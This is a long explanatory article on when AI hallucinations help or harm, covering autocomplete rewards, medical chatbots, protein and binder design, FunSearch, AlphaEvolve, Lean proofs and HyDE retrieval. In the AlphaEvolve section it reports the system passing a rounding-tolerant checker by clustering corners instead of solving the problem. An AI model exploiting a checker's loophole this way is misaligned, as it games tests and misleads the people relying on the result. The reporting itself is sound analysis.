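Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab or ignores by typing on. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained the model to decide when to show nothing. In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when its chance of being accepted is above 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%, so a suggestion can be worth showing even if the programmer will probably reject it.

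The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers mostly lost suggestions they would have rejected.

A wrong suggestion does little harm because the reader already knows what they meant to write, but checking it takes longer than it seems. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot spent an average of about 4 seconds verifying a suggestion before accepting it. They sometimes checked again after accepting, and including that time raised the average to about 7 seconds. For ordinary text, *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024) found that people did not spend longer on longer suggestions, and that a run of wrong suggestions did not make them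 less likely to accept the next one.

Cursor's reward measures whether the programmer accepts a suggestion, not whether the code is right, so an invented package name counts as a success if the programmer accepts it. The 25% threshold leaves out the harm that comes later, when the installation fails or an attacker's software runs.

### Brainstorming, and a recipe for chlorine gas

In a brainstorming session, people agree to produce many ideas first and judge them later. If each of 20 ideas has a 5% chance of being worth pursuing, the chance that at least one is worth pursuing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes that the ideas are independent, and the chance would be much lower for 20 variations on one idea. A bad idea wastes only the few seconds it takes to read and reject, provided somebody does reject it.

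In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown describes a supermarket app that broke this condition. The app invented recipes from the ingredients in a customer's basket. It recommended one of them, an "aromatic water mix", as a refreshing drink without mentioning that it would have produced chlorine gas.

Most of the app's recipes may have been edible, but under the rule that is not enough. If poisoning is 100,000 times as bad as a pleasant new dinner is good, a recipe needs a better than 99.999% chance of being safe before anyone should follow it unchecked. Shoppers who know chemistry would notice the problem, but the makers of an app for the general public can't assume that every user will. A program that rejected every non-food ingredient would be easy to run and have a high *d*, at least for this kind of mistake.

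### A list of diagnoses for a doctor

Medicine is the usual example of a field that cannot tolerate hallucination. Interconnects' *Specifying hallucinations* takes this view because the possible harm is so large and the healthcare system is not designed to filter out errors at every step. A reader commenting below the article partly disagrees, and suggests that offering a doctor possible diagnoses to consider may do little harm, but that treating those guesses as confirmation would be harmful.

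The rule supports the comment, within limits. Suppose a model suggests a rare hormone disorder that the doctor had not considered, and the patient has a 3% chance of having it. In invented units, finding the disorder early is worth +100, treating a patient who doesn't have it is worth −20, and doing a blood test is worth −1. The test is negative for 95% of patients without the disorder and positive for every patient with it. Testing is then worth about +1 on average, and starting treatment without testing about −16. If the chance were only 1%, testing would be worth about −1. A long list of remote possibilities can therefore do harm if the doctor feels obliged to investigate all of them.

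The calculation also assumes a doctor who uses the list as intended. The comment acknowledges that users are not always so responsible and that designers of safety-critical systems plan for mistakes. A worried patient with the same list has no blood test available and may not know which suggestions are far-fetched.

### Invented answers from simulated patients

Medical students practise taking a history, which means questioning a patient about symptoms, past illnesses and daily life. Actors often play the patients, but they are expensive, so some medical schools have tried chatbots. The chatbot works from a written case, and no case can cover everything a student might ask.

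*A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 28 students questioned GPT-3.5 playing Ferdinand Wunderlich, a fictitious 48-year-old with nausea, weight loss and fatigue. The script did not cover 195 of the students' questions, and the model answered 110 of these with invented details. For example, it answered a question about recent holidays with the detail that Wunderlich had not travelled because of the pandemic.

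One researcher graded every answer for medical plausibility, consulting a second only about unclear cases. The scale ran from +2 for a plausible answer highly specific to the case to −2 for a very implausible one. About 98% of all answers were rated plausible, but that figure includes the many answers that came straight from the script, so it doesn't show what share of the invented answers were plausible.

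One of the worst answers was a calculation error. In the script, Wunderlich drinks 4 to 5 litres of water a day, but the model gave his weekly intake as 10 to 12 litres instead of about 30. Unlike the invented holiday plans, this answer could have led a student who believed it to miss the diagnosis, because great thirst is an important sign of high blood sugar.

*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of GPT-4o, using five cases about patients facing surgery. Four trainee anaesthetists asked 547 questions. The researchers had encouraged the model to add details missing from the case if they did not affect the main medical problem, and 79 answers contained additions. Two reviewers judged all 79 medically reasonable. The only faults were four refusals to give information that was in the case.

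Trewren and colleagues report no hallucinations because they count only unfounded fabrications and factual errors. In the broader sense, all 79 additions are useful hallucinations. The result is encouraging, but finding no faults in 79 additions is still compatible with a true fault rate of almost 4%. The reviewers had themselves edited the cases, which another language model had drafted, and some of their judgements were generous. For example, when a simulated patient denied having any dental crowns although the examination notes listed one, the reviewers accepted the answer because real patients forget such things.

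In another answer, the simulated patient reported taking 30 units of one insulin at night and 8 units of another with meals, although the case gave no doses. A realistic dose makes the conversation more natural for a student practising an interview, and nobody will receive the insulin. Trewren and colleagues warn that an invented dose in a real patient's record could lead to a wrong prescription. Because the dose is realistic, the error would also be harder to spot on a ward.

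### Whether hallucination is a feature

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended hallucination as a source of value in a September 2023 conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. According to Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that much of the value of AI systems is closely tied to "the fact that they do hallucinate", because they can come up with new ideas and a database can't. He said that a model that said only what it was completely sure of would lack the "magic" that people like. He also said that people want models to be "creative when you want and factual when you want". A fuller transcript, Ask More of AI's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, includes his remark that OpenAI was working on this, which the edited version omits.

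In a December 2023 post, Karpathy called language models "dream machines" and wrote that hallucination "is not a bug, it is LLM's greatest feature", as quoted in Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*. Karpathy contrasted them with a search engine, which never dreams and so never produces anything new. But Karpathy distinguished the model from the assistant that a company builds around it, and argued that the assistant does have a hallucination problem, which developers should fix.

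Bown agrees with Karpathy about the mechanism and would also call everything the model produces a hallucination, but objects that creativity does not require getting facts wrong. People can imagine things without mistaking them for facts. Psychologists describe creative work as a search in which one process generates ideas and another evaluates them. A language model is a powerful generator, but the user has to do the final evaluation, because only the user knows what the idea is for. According to *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, in Communications of the ACM, a model with no hallucinations could still be creative, though more predictable.

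The decision rule helps show what is right in each position. Altman's imaginary model answers only when it is certain, so its correctness threshold is 100%. *L*/(*B* + *L*) reaches 100% only if a wrong answer is infinitely bad or a right one is worthless, so in most settings such a model would withhold guesses that people could use. Bown is right that the value doesn't come from the errors themselves. In both formulas, all the benefit comes from right guesses, and wrong ones appear only as a loss. A wrong idea occasionally inspires a good one, but then the benefit comes from the second idea, after somebody has recognised what was wrong with the first.

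Another objection is that a guess presented as a guess is not a hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines hallucinations as confident errors, meaning wrong information given without an appropriate qualification. The paper suggests that models will probably never separate all their true statements from their false ones. If so, a model that can only answer or abstain would sometimes have to mislead people or withhold much that is true. A model could instead express uncertainty, provided the wording matches how uncertain it actually is. On this definition, Altman and Karpathy are praising something other than hallucination. OpenAI's usage has moved in this direction. Its 2025 summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues calls hallucinations "plausible but false statements" and says the company is working to reduce them.

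Part of this dispute is only about what "hallucination" means. Under the broader definition, an honest guess is still a hallucination, and it can also be a useful prediction. Under either definition, a confident wrong answer gives the reader "no cue to check it" (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026). A label such as "possibly" raises *d* in the rule, because people are more likely to test a statement they know is a guess. The label works only if the model uses it selectively. If every sentence contains "possibly", readers must check everything or, more likely, will stop checking.

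### How a guess loses its label

Labels are easy to lose when people copy text. Suppose a council officer asks a model about the Tarnley footbridge, and people copy the model's answer through several documents.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | The closure probably hurt nearby shops. |
| The officer's notes | Closure hurt nearby shops (from chatbot, check) |
| A report to the council | The closure hurt nearby shops. |
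| The local newspaper | A council report found that the closure hurt nearby shops. |

The newspaper's readers now have a finding with an official source, although nobody has looked at the shops' takings. Nobody in this chain lied, and each writer only tidied the sentence a little.

A guess can lose its value when it is no longer labelled as a guess. The boiler engineer who knew that the faulty valve was only a guess tested it and gained £5.20 on average. If the engineer instead writes "valve faulty" on the job sheet before testing, a colleague may order a new valve. The probability that the valve is faulty is still 10%, but the colleague has no reason to check, so the same guess now loses £170 on average.

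An Interconnects article predicts that this will happen inside companies. Employees will paste chatbot output into internal documents, where standards of accuracy are low, and new colleagues will later rely on it. The article has no data on how often this happens. In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ted Selker compares a chatbot's answer to a friend's story in a bar, which a sensible listener would check before repeating.

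Some people who represent themselves in court file material that AI tools have invented. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, finds it unsurprising that they turn to free or cheap AI tools, since most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer. Once filed, a chatbot's guess becomes a formal statement to a judge, and the person who filed it may have neither the training nor the legal database needed to check it.

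Copying can also make automatic checks fail. If a search program later retrieves the newspaper's sentence about the Tarnley shops and places it in a model's prompt, the model can repeat it. A checker that compares the answer with its source will then find full support for a claim that began as a guess.

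## Systems that generate guesses and check them

An automatic system's guesses can be useful even if most are wrong, as long as something checks them. The checker may be a laboratory test, a computer program, a proof checker or another language model, and these differ greatly in how many errors they catch.

If *p* is again the share of guesses that are right and *d* the share of wrong ones that the checker catches, and the checker accepts every right guess, the share of accepted guesses that are right is

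*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If one guess in 10,000 is right and the checker rejects 99% of the wrong ones, only about 1% of the accepted guesses are right. The checker would have to reject 99.99% of the wrong guesses to raise that share to half. With a perfect checker, every accepted guess is right, no matter how rare right guesses are.

### Protein design by "hallucination"

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues invented proteins using trRosetta, a network that predicts this shape from the sequence. They took the word "hallucination" from image programs such as Google's DeepDream, which can alter a picture until a face-recognition network gives it a high score.

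Their method works as follows:

1. A program generates a random sequence of 100 amino acids.
2. For every pair of amino acids, trRosetta predicts how far apart they will be in the folded protein and how they will be oriented. The predictions are vague at first, because a random sequence almost never folds into a definite shape.
3. The program measures how much these predictions differ from a background distribution, which depends only on the length of the protein and how far apart the two amino acids are along the chain.
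4. It replaces one amino acid at random and runs trRosetta again.
5. If the difference from the background has grown, the program keeps the replacement. Otherwise it usually undoes it.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 many thousands of times, then converts the predicted distances and orientations into a three-dimensional structure.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives distance range *i* a probability *P*ᵢ and the background gives it *Q*ᵢ, the divergence is

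Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

In a simplified example with ten distance ranges, the background gives each a probability of 10%. A prediction identical to the background has a divergence of zero, while one that puts 90% on a single range and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of about 1.76. The search therefore favours sequences for which trRosetta makes sharp predictions. In step 5, the program keeps a replacement that lowers the divergence by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), so the search doesn't get stuck at the first small improvement. As in text generation, a higher temperature *T* makes the search more random.

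A sharp prediction is weak evidence that the protein will fold, because the program searched for sequences that give sharp predictions and might have found one that exploits a flaw in trRosetta. Anishchenko and colleagues therefore used other checks. They generated 2,000 proteins and picked 129 with varied shapes. Rosetta, a program based on the physics of folding, found a lowest-energy shape close to the design for 82 of them. The researchers then inserted genes for all 129 into bacteria. Only 27 (21%) yielded protein that stayed in single molecules or small groups, and the light absorption of all 27 was consistent with the intended structure.

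The team determined the detailed structures of three proteins, one of them after changing some amino acids on its surface. The structures differed from the designs by about 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The first two are close matches. In the third, each half matched well but the halves were slightly out of line. None of the three proteins had a sequence related to that of a protein with a known structure, so the network had not simply reproduced a training example.

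### Designing proteins that bind to a target

Drug developers often want a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. Designing one used to take many attempts. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% of the time for some targets. For *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), researchers generated about 2 million designs per target and tested about 20,000 of them in the laboratory.

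BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, applies hallucination to this problem. It starts with a random binder sequence and uses AlphaFold2 to predict how the binder and target would fit together. It then calculates which changes to the sequence would raise AlphaFold2's confidence, rather than trying replacements at random as Anishchenko and colleagues did. It does this by backpropagation, which developers also use to train neural networks. Another network, ProteinMPNN, then redesigns part of the sequence, and BindCraft filters the results with AlphaFold2 and Rosetta. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, the developers report that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target.

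Other researchers have had mixed results with BindCraft. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes a test on peptides, which are shorter chains than BindCraft was built for. With the standard settings, BindCraft produced working binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5. It also produced peptides for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that many cancer drugs target, but none bound detectably.

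*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a larger test from Anthropic, in which two Claude models ran whole design projects with public software. The models chose where on each target to bind, generated and scored candidates, and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each project. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding without knowing how Claude had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and the rate was 49% among the designs that Claude ranked first.

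Success by target ranged from 72 of 90 designs for the receptor TREM2 to none of 90 for the bacterial protein MBP. The result doesn't measure hallucination alone, since ten programs contributed designs and only 135 designs came from a version of BindCraft. The seven most-used programs had success rates between 22% and 43%, but Claude chose which programs to use for each target, so these rates don't show which program is best.

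Some published success rates count targets instead of designs. *BoltzGen* reports strong binders for six of nine new targets (66%), after testing at most 15 designs per target. Claude found at least one binder of any strength for 14 of 15 targets (93%), although 73% of its designs failed.

Software filters save laboratory work but miss many failures. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores help biologists decide which parts of a structure to trust, and in the Claude projects, designs with higher confidence scores from prediction networks were more likely to bind. But the median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for two targets with many binders. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* combined 11 studies covering 614 proteins designed to fold on their own, of which 269 met every laboratory criterion. About two-thirds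 of the failures were insoluble or clumped together, which a good prediction of a single molecule's shape does not rule out.

A software filter may also accept most of what it receives. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of some 28,000 hallucinated designs passed the computer checks, compared with 0.39% for an older method on a simpler problem. The higher rate saves computing time, but only laboratory tests can show how many of the accepted designs fold.

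Laboratory measurements can be wrong too. The two laboratories in the Claude study used different methods and agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. The team examined the raw measurements and found that some apparent binding signals were artefacts.

### Running programs to find good ones

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs that solve mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies a program that scores solutions, and a language model repeatedly writes new versions of one part of a program for solving the problem. FunSearch runs each version, discards those that crash, take too long or give an invalid result, and stores the rest with their scores. It then puts some of the higher-scoring programs into the model's next prompt.

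One of the problems was to find a large cap set, a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest cap set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote only the rule for ordering the points. A fixed program then added points in that order and skipped any that would complete a line, so a poor rule could produce a small cap set but not an invalid one.

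A search typically generated about a million programs, and only 4 of 140 searches in eight dimensions found a set of 512 points. A chatbot with this success rate would be useless, but here each failure used only a little computing time, and anyone can verify the final answer by checking that no three of its points are in a line.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method from short functions to whole programs. It can test candidates in stages, running slower tests only on programs that pass quick, easy ones. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

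The scoring program can have loopholes. Terence Tao, a mathematician who tried AlphaEvolve on many problems with three colleagues, gave an example in a November 2025 blog post. They wanted a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Their checker allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve could pass without solving the problem by putting many corners in almost the same place. Exact arithmetic would close this loophole, but people have to think of such fixes, and the longer the system searches, the more likely it is to find a loophole they missed.

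### Checking proofs with Lean

When a language model writes a mathematical proof in ordinary language, it can include a convincing but false step or cite a theorem that does not exist. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. If a model cites an invented theorem, Lean reports an error because the theorem is not in its library. The model can then use the error message to try again.

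By 2026, AI companies were using Lean for results at the frontier of mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the result without checking every step by hand.

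People who use Lean still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all numbers greater than 2, but mistakenly writes the condition as "greater than 2 and less than 2". No number meets that condition, so the statement is true but worthless, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Reviewers also look for additional assumptions and placeholders that leave part of a proof unfinished. These checks require expertise, but a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

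### Searching with an invented document

HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) uses invented text to find real documents. Suppose someone asks how long the Tarnley footbridge was shut. A language model first writes a passage that answers the question, such as "The Tarnley footbridge was closed for six months while workers replaced its deck." The duration and the kind of repair are wrong. But the passage resembles a newspaper's report on the closure more closely than the question does, because the passage and the report both describe a closure and repairs.

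An encoder, a network that converts text into a list of numbers called a vector, then processes the passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, combine *N* invented passages *d*₁ to *d*_N with the original question *q*:

*v* = (*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*_N) + *f*(*q*)) / (*N* + 1)

where *f* is the encoder. The search program returns the real documents whose vectors are most similar to *v*.

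Gao and colleagues suggest that the encoder filters out false details because a short vector cannot preserve everything in a passage. Averaging the vectors of several passages should help too, since the passages may give different wrong durations but will all be about the bridge. A false detail can make the search return the wrong document, but it cannot alter the document's text, and the reader never needs to see the invented passages.

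The researchers tested HyDE on a standard set of web searches from 2019. They scored each method from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The encoder scored 44.5 with the questions alone and 61.3 with HyDE. BM25, an older method that matches words, scored 50.6.

Later results suggest that HyDE helps mainly when the model can already produce part of the answer. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, used HyDE to find evidence for or against factual claims. On a test based on Wikipedia, the top five results contained 26.8% of the relevant evidence without HyDE and 37.3% with it. With HyDE, the figure was 40.0% for claims where the invented passage contained a sentence that the real evidence supported, and 23.4% for the other claims.

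The 23.4% does not prove that HyDE made the search worse for those claims, because Yoon and colleagues compare it with a baseline for all claims. The claims that the model knew nothing about may have been harder to search for anyway. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison for a related method, Query2doc, which adds an invented passage to the question. It compares searches for the same questions with and without the passage. With BM25 on a set of web searches, adding the passage raised the score by 4.0 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 when it did not.

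Whether HyDE helps also depends on the search method. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) found that HyDE added about 87 terms to the average query, 57 of which appeared in no relevant document. Across all tests, it lowered the ranking score very slightly. It improved results on three of four collections with the encoder that Gao and colleagues had used, but made them worse on five of six with SPLADE, a stronger method that weights individual words. Their own filter cut the unsupported terms to about four per query, with about the same ranking quality as HyDE, so most of those terms seem to contribute nothing to the search.

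### Invented descriptions of molecules

In the examples so far, a test or a search through real documents comes between the guess and its use. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried using hallucinated text without either step. They asked seven language models to describe molecules from their SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. They then added each description to a prompt containing a yes-or-no question about the same molecule.

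The five questions were whether the molecule inhibits HIV, whether it enters the brain from the blood, whether it failed clinical trials because it was toxic, whether it has side effects on the breasts or reproductive system, and whether it harms mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" molecule a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" molecule. Random guessing gives 50%.

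The table shows averages over the five questions. The researchers took accurate descriptions from PubChem, a chemical database. The last column gives the number of models, out of seven, whose descriptions raised the average above the result without a description.

| Model answering | No description | PubChem | Written by GPT-4o | Helpful sets of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2% | 60.7% | 52.3% | 0 of 7 |
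| Ministral-8B | 56.6% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 4 of 7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 3 of 7 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1% | 45.5% | 53.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 7 of 7 |

Yuan and colleagues emphasise the large gains. Falcon3-Mamba scored 9.6 points higher with GPT-4o's descriptions than with none, and 8.2 points higher than with the accurate ones. Llama-3.1 gained 15.8 points from descriptions by Llama-3.

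However, the descriptions mostly helped models that had been doing worse than chance. Only 2 of 21 combinations produced a gain in the three models that started above 50%, compared with 21 of 28 in the other four. Reversing the rankings of a model that scores 41.7% would give 58.3%, which is better than the 57.5% Llama-3.1 scored with Llama-3's descriptions. Reversing Falcon3-Mamba's rankings would give 55.9%, compared with the 53.7% it scored with GPT-4o's descriptions.

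Some test sets were also very small. The clinical trial set had 148 molecules, and only 11 were "yes" cases. Moving one "yes" case from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the score by 9 points. This test accounts for almost half of Falcon3-Mamba's average gain from GPT-4o's descriptions.

The researchers also looked for the descriptions that helped Falcon3-Mamba most, where it answered correctly and more confidently than with any baseline. They found 18,872 cases and had another language model classify the errors. About 85% were wrong statements about the molecule's structure, and 12% were unsupported claims about its effects or uses. Without the same breakdown for unhelpful descriptions, these figures don't show that structural errors caused the improvement, since such errors may simply be the most common kind.

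A simpler explanation is that the descriptions may have made Falcon3-Mamba more likely to answer "no" to everything. That answer is correct for 96% of the HIV molecules but only 16% of those in the brain test. This would fit the results, in which descriptions from six of the seven models helped on 78% to 92% of the HIV molecules but on only 16% to 26% of those in the brain test.

Extra text alone could explain part of the gain. Accurate descriptions also add text, but they improved Falcon3-Mamba's result by only 1.3 points, so the model did not respond equally to all additions. However, the accurate descriptions came from a fixed template and differed from the hallucinated ones in style as well as content. A better test, which Yuan and colleagues did not run, would give each molecule a description written for a different molecule, in the same style and of similar length. Without that control,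 the experiment does not show that false statements about a molecule help a model predict its properties.

Even if the gains are real, a chemist could not easily use them. The system does not check descriptions before the model uses them, and the researchers could identify the helpful ones only because they already knew the correct answers.

### Hypotheses judged by a language model

Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, tested a system whose checker is also a language model. One model proposes speculative hypotheses, and a second criticises them with the help of web search. A third condenses the criticism into instructions for the next attempt. After eight rounds, an evaluator rates the feasibility of the final hypotheses as low, medium or high.

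The experiment compared the full system with five alternatives. Two were a direct request to a model and a model that revises its own answer (self-reflection). The other three were the full system with one part removed: the condensing step, the web search or the "lateral lenses", which are prompts to borrow ideas from other fields. Each of the six versions ran 30 times, for 180 runs in total, but the runs covered only two problems, how to desalinate water and how to resolve a deadlock in parliament. The first problem used two random seeds and the second used one, which gave three separate blocks for comparison.

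The main measure, structural validity, is the share of hypotheses that were specific, feasible, logically possible and not duplicates. The evaluator judged feasibility. Specificity depended partly on keywords, such as terms for a mechanism or a measurement.

| Version | Rated feasible | Structurally valid |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 68% | 41% |
| Self-reflection | 95% | 66% |
| Without condensing step | 97% | 50% |
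| Without web search | 94% | 41% |
| Without lateral lenses | 100% | 56% |
| Full system | 94% | 44% |

Self-reflection did best on structural validity, although it is much simpler than the full system. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that the full system is not generally superior, but suggests that it has advantages for problems with strict physical or legal limits. The scores don't support that suggestion. On desalination, which has strict physical limits, 75% of the self-reflection hypotheses were structurally valid, compared with 57% for the full system, and the two methods' feasibility ratings were almost the same. The evidence for the full system consists mainly of a few selected examples.

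One of these hypotheses proposes freezing seawater with cyclopentane to form crystals that exclude salt. Chemists had studied this method for years before the experiment. The system's originality scores could not show whether a hypothesis was new to science, because they compared its wording with other outputs from the experiment and not with published research.

Rodríguez Álvarez, who carried out the study while in secondary school, acknowledges most of these limits, including the small number of problems and the use of one language model to judge others. The study also didn't adjust for the full system's greater use of computing, and nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory or a parliament.

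### How much each checker rejects

The following table lists the checker in each case and, where known, how many candidates it rejected.

| Case | Checker | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| trRosetta proteins | Laboratory test of folding | 102 of 129 |
| Claude's binder designs | Binding measured by two laboratories | 966 of 1,320 |
| Repeat proteins | Prediction software | About 26% of 28,000 |
| FunSearch | Running and scoring each program | Unknown, but 136 of 140 searches missed the record |
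| AI proofs | Lean's kernel | Unknown |
| HyDE | None for the invented passage, but the search returns only real documents | None |
| Molecule descriptions | None | None |
| Scientific hypotheses, full system | Language model rating feasibility | About 6%, or 56% including the other tests |

A good checker rejects wrong candidates and keeps correct ones. A high rejection rate is not enough to show this, since a program that rejected everything would also reject every discovery. Laboratory tests and Lean can check candidates well because their results do not depend on how plausible a guess sounds. A language model judging another model's hypothesis relies largely on the same kind of knowledge that produced it, so the two models may make the same mistakes.

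The feasibility rating in the last row also rejects too few wrong hypotheses to help much. Suppose 10% of a system's hypotheses are right, and the evaluator accepts all of these but rejects only 6% of the wrong ones. By the formula for accepted guesses, the share of right hypotheses rises from 10% to 10.6%.

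## Whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

Developers can use a checker to remove a model's wrong guesses, or they can try to make the model produce fewer of them in the first place, which might remove useful guesses too. Creativity and hallucination overlap inside the model, but some ways of reducing errors seem to reduce creativity little, if at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It calls creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds", because new ideas and fabrications both come from choosing unlikely continuations and recombining what the model has learned.

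### Valid outputs and a wide range of outputs

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game between an algorithm and an opponent. Both know a list of candidate sets of strings, and the list and each set can be infinite. The opponent secretly picks one set, *K*, and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a member of *K* that the opponent has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the algorithm whether its output was right. It succeeds if it eventually stops making errors, however long that takes.

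They prove that a single algorithm can succeed with every such list. This is surprising because Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which set the opponent picked. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm takes candidate sets that fit the revealed strings, arranges them in a chain with each set inside the one before, and outputs a string from a set far down the chain. Once *K* is in the chain, every set below it contains only valid strings, but may contain very little of *K*.

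Suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate is the set of all whole numbers. The others, one for each *n*, contain the numbers from 1 to *n* and all powers of ten. If the opponent has revealed 1 to 50, the safest output is 100, which belongs to every remaining candidate. An algorithm that always chooses the safest output continues with 1,000, 10,000 and so on. It makes no errors, but if *K* is the set of all whole numbers, it produces a vanishing share of the valid outputs. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

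Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a model can avoid both errors and narrowing. To do so, the set of strings it can output must come to match the unseen part of *K* exactly as the training data grow. They prove that if Gold's task is impossible for a list, no model that generates text token by token can meet this requirement for that list. Gold's task is impossible for most interesting lists.

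The whole-number example shows why. The opponent first reveals only members of the set for *n* = 50, until the algorithm's range matches the rest of that set. The opponent then reveals 51 and waits until the range matches the next set, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent reveals every whole number, but the algorithm's range is too narrow infinitely often.

The result depends on how one measures range. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, count everything the algorithm outputs during the whole game, which they call *O*. They give an algorithm whose errors stop and for which

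lim inf |*O* ∩ {first *N* strings of *K*}| / *N* ≥ 1/2 as *N* grows

The algorithm eventually covers at least about half of *K*. No algorithm can guarantee a higher share, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings first.

In the whole-number example, an algorithm can achieve wide coverage by making a risky guess, such as the smallest unused number, each time the opponent rules out another candidate. If *K* is one of the narrow sets, the opponent does this only finitely many times, so the errors stop. If *K* contains every whole number, the algorithm keeps guessing and every guess is correct.

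Coverage can average one half and still have large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the conflict returns when range is measured locally, because good coverage in one region can no longer make up for a gap elsewhere. Allowing more errors does not always improve coverage. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) construct a collection of sets, too large to put in a numbered list, for which an algorithm can stop making errors but can guarantee only a zero share of *K*. Allowing a higher rate of hallucination does not raise that guarantee above zero.

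These theorems have little bearing on creativity as people usually understand it, because a dull sentence widens a model's range as much as an original one. They also don't establish how many errors a model with a finite amount of training must make. If *K* includes stories and clearly labelled guesses, a model can produce them without error.

Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that the model learns only from valid examples. They show that if it receives invalid examples too, it can produce the full range of valid outputs without errors for every countable list. In the whole-number example, learning that 51 is invalid would rule out the set of all whole numbers. People provide some of this information when they mark bad answers during post-training, so the theorem gives a reason to expect that post-training can reduce the conflict.

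### Three ways of reducing errors

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025), the researchers expected methods that reduce hallucination to reduce creativity as well. They tested three:

- Chain of Verification makes the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise.
- DoLa compares layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text. It subtracts the token scores computed from an earlier layer from those of the last one, which favours tokens that gain support along the way.
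- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

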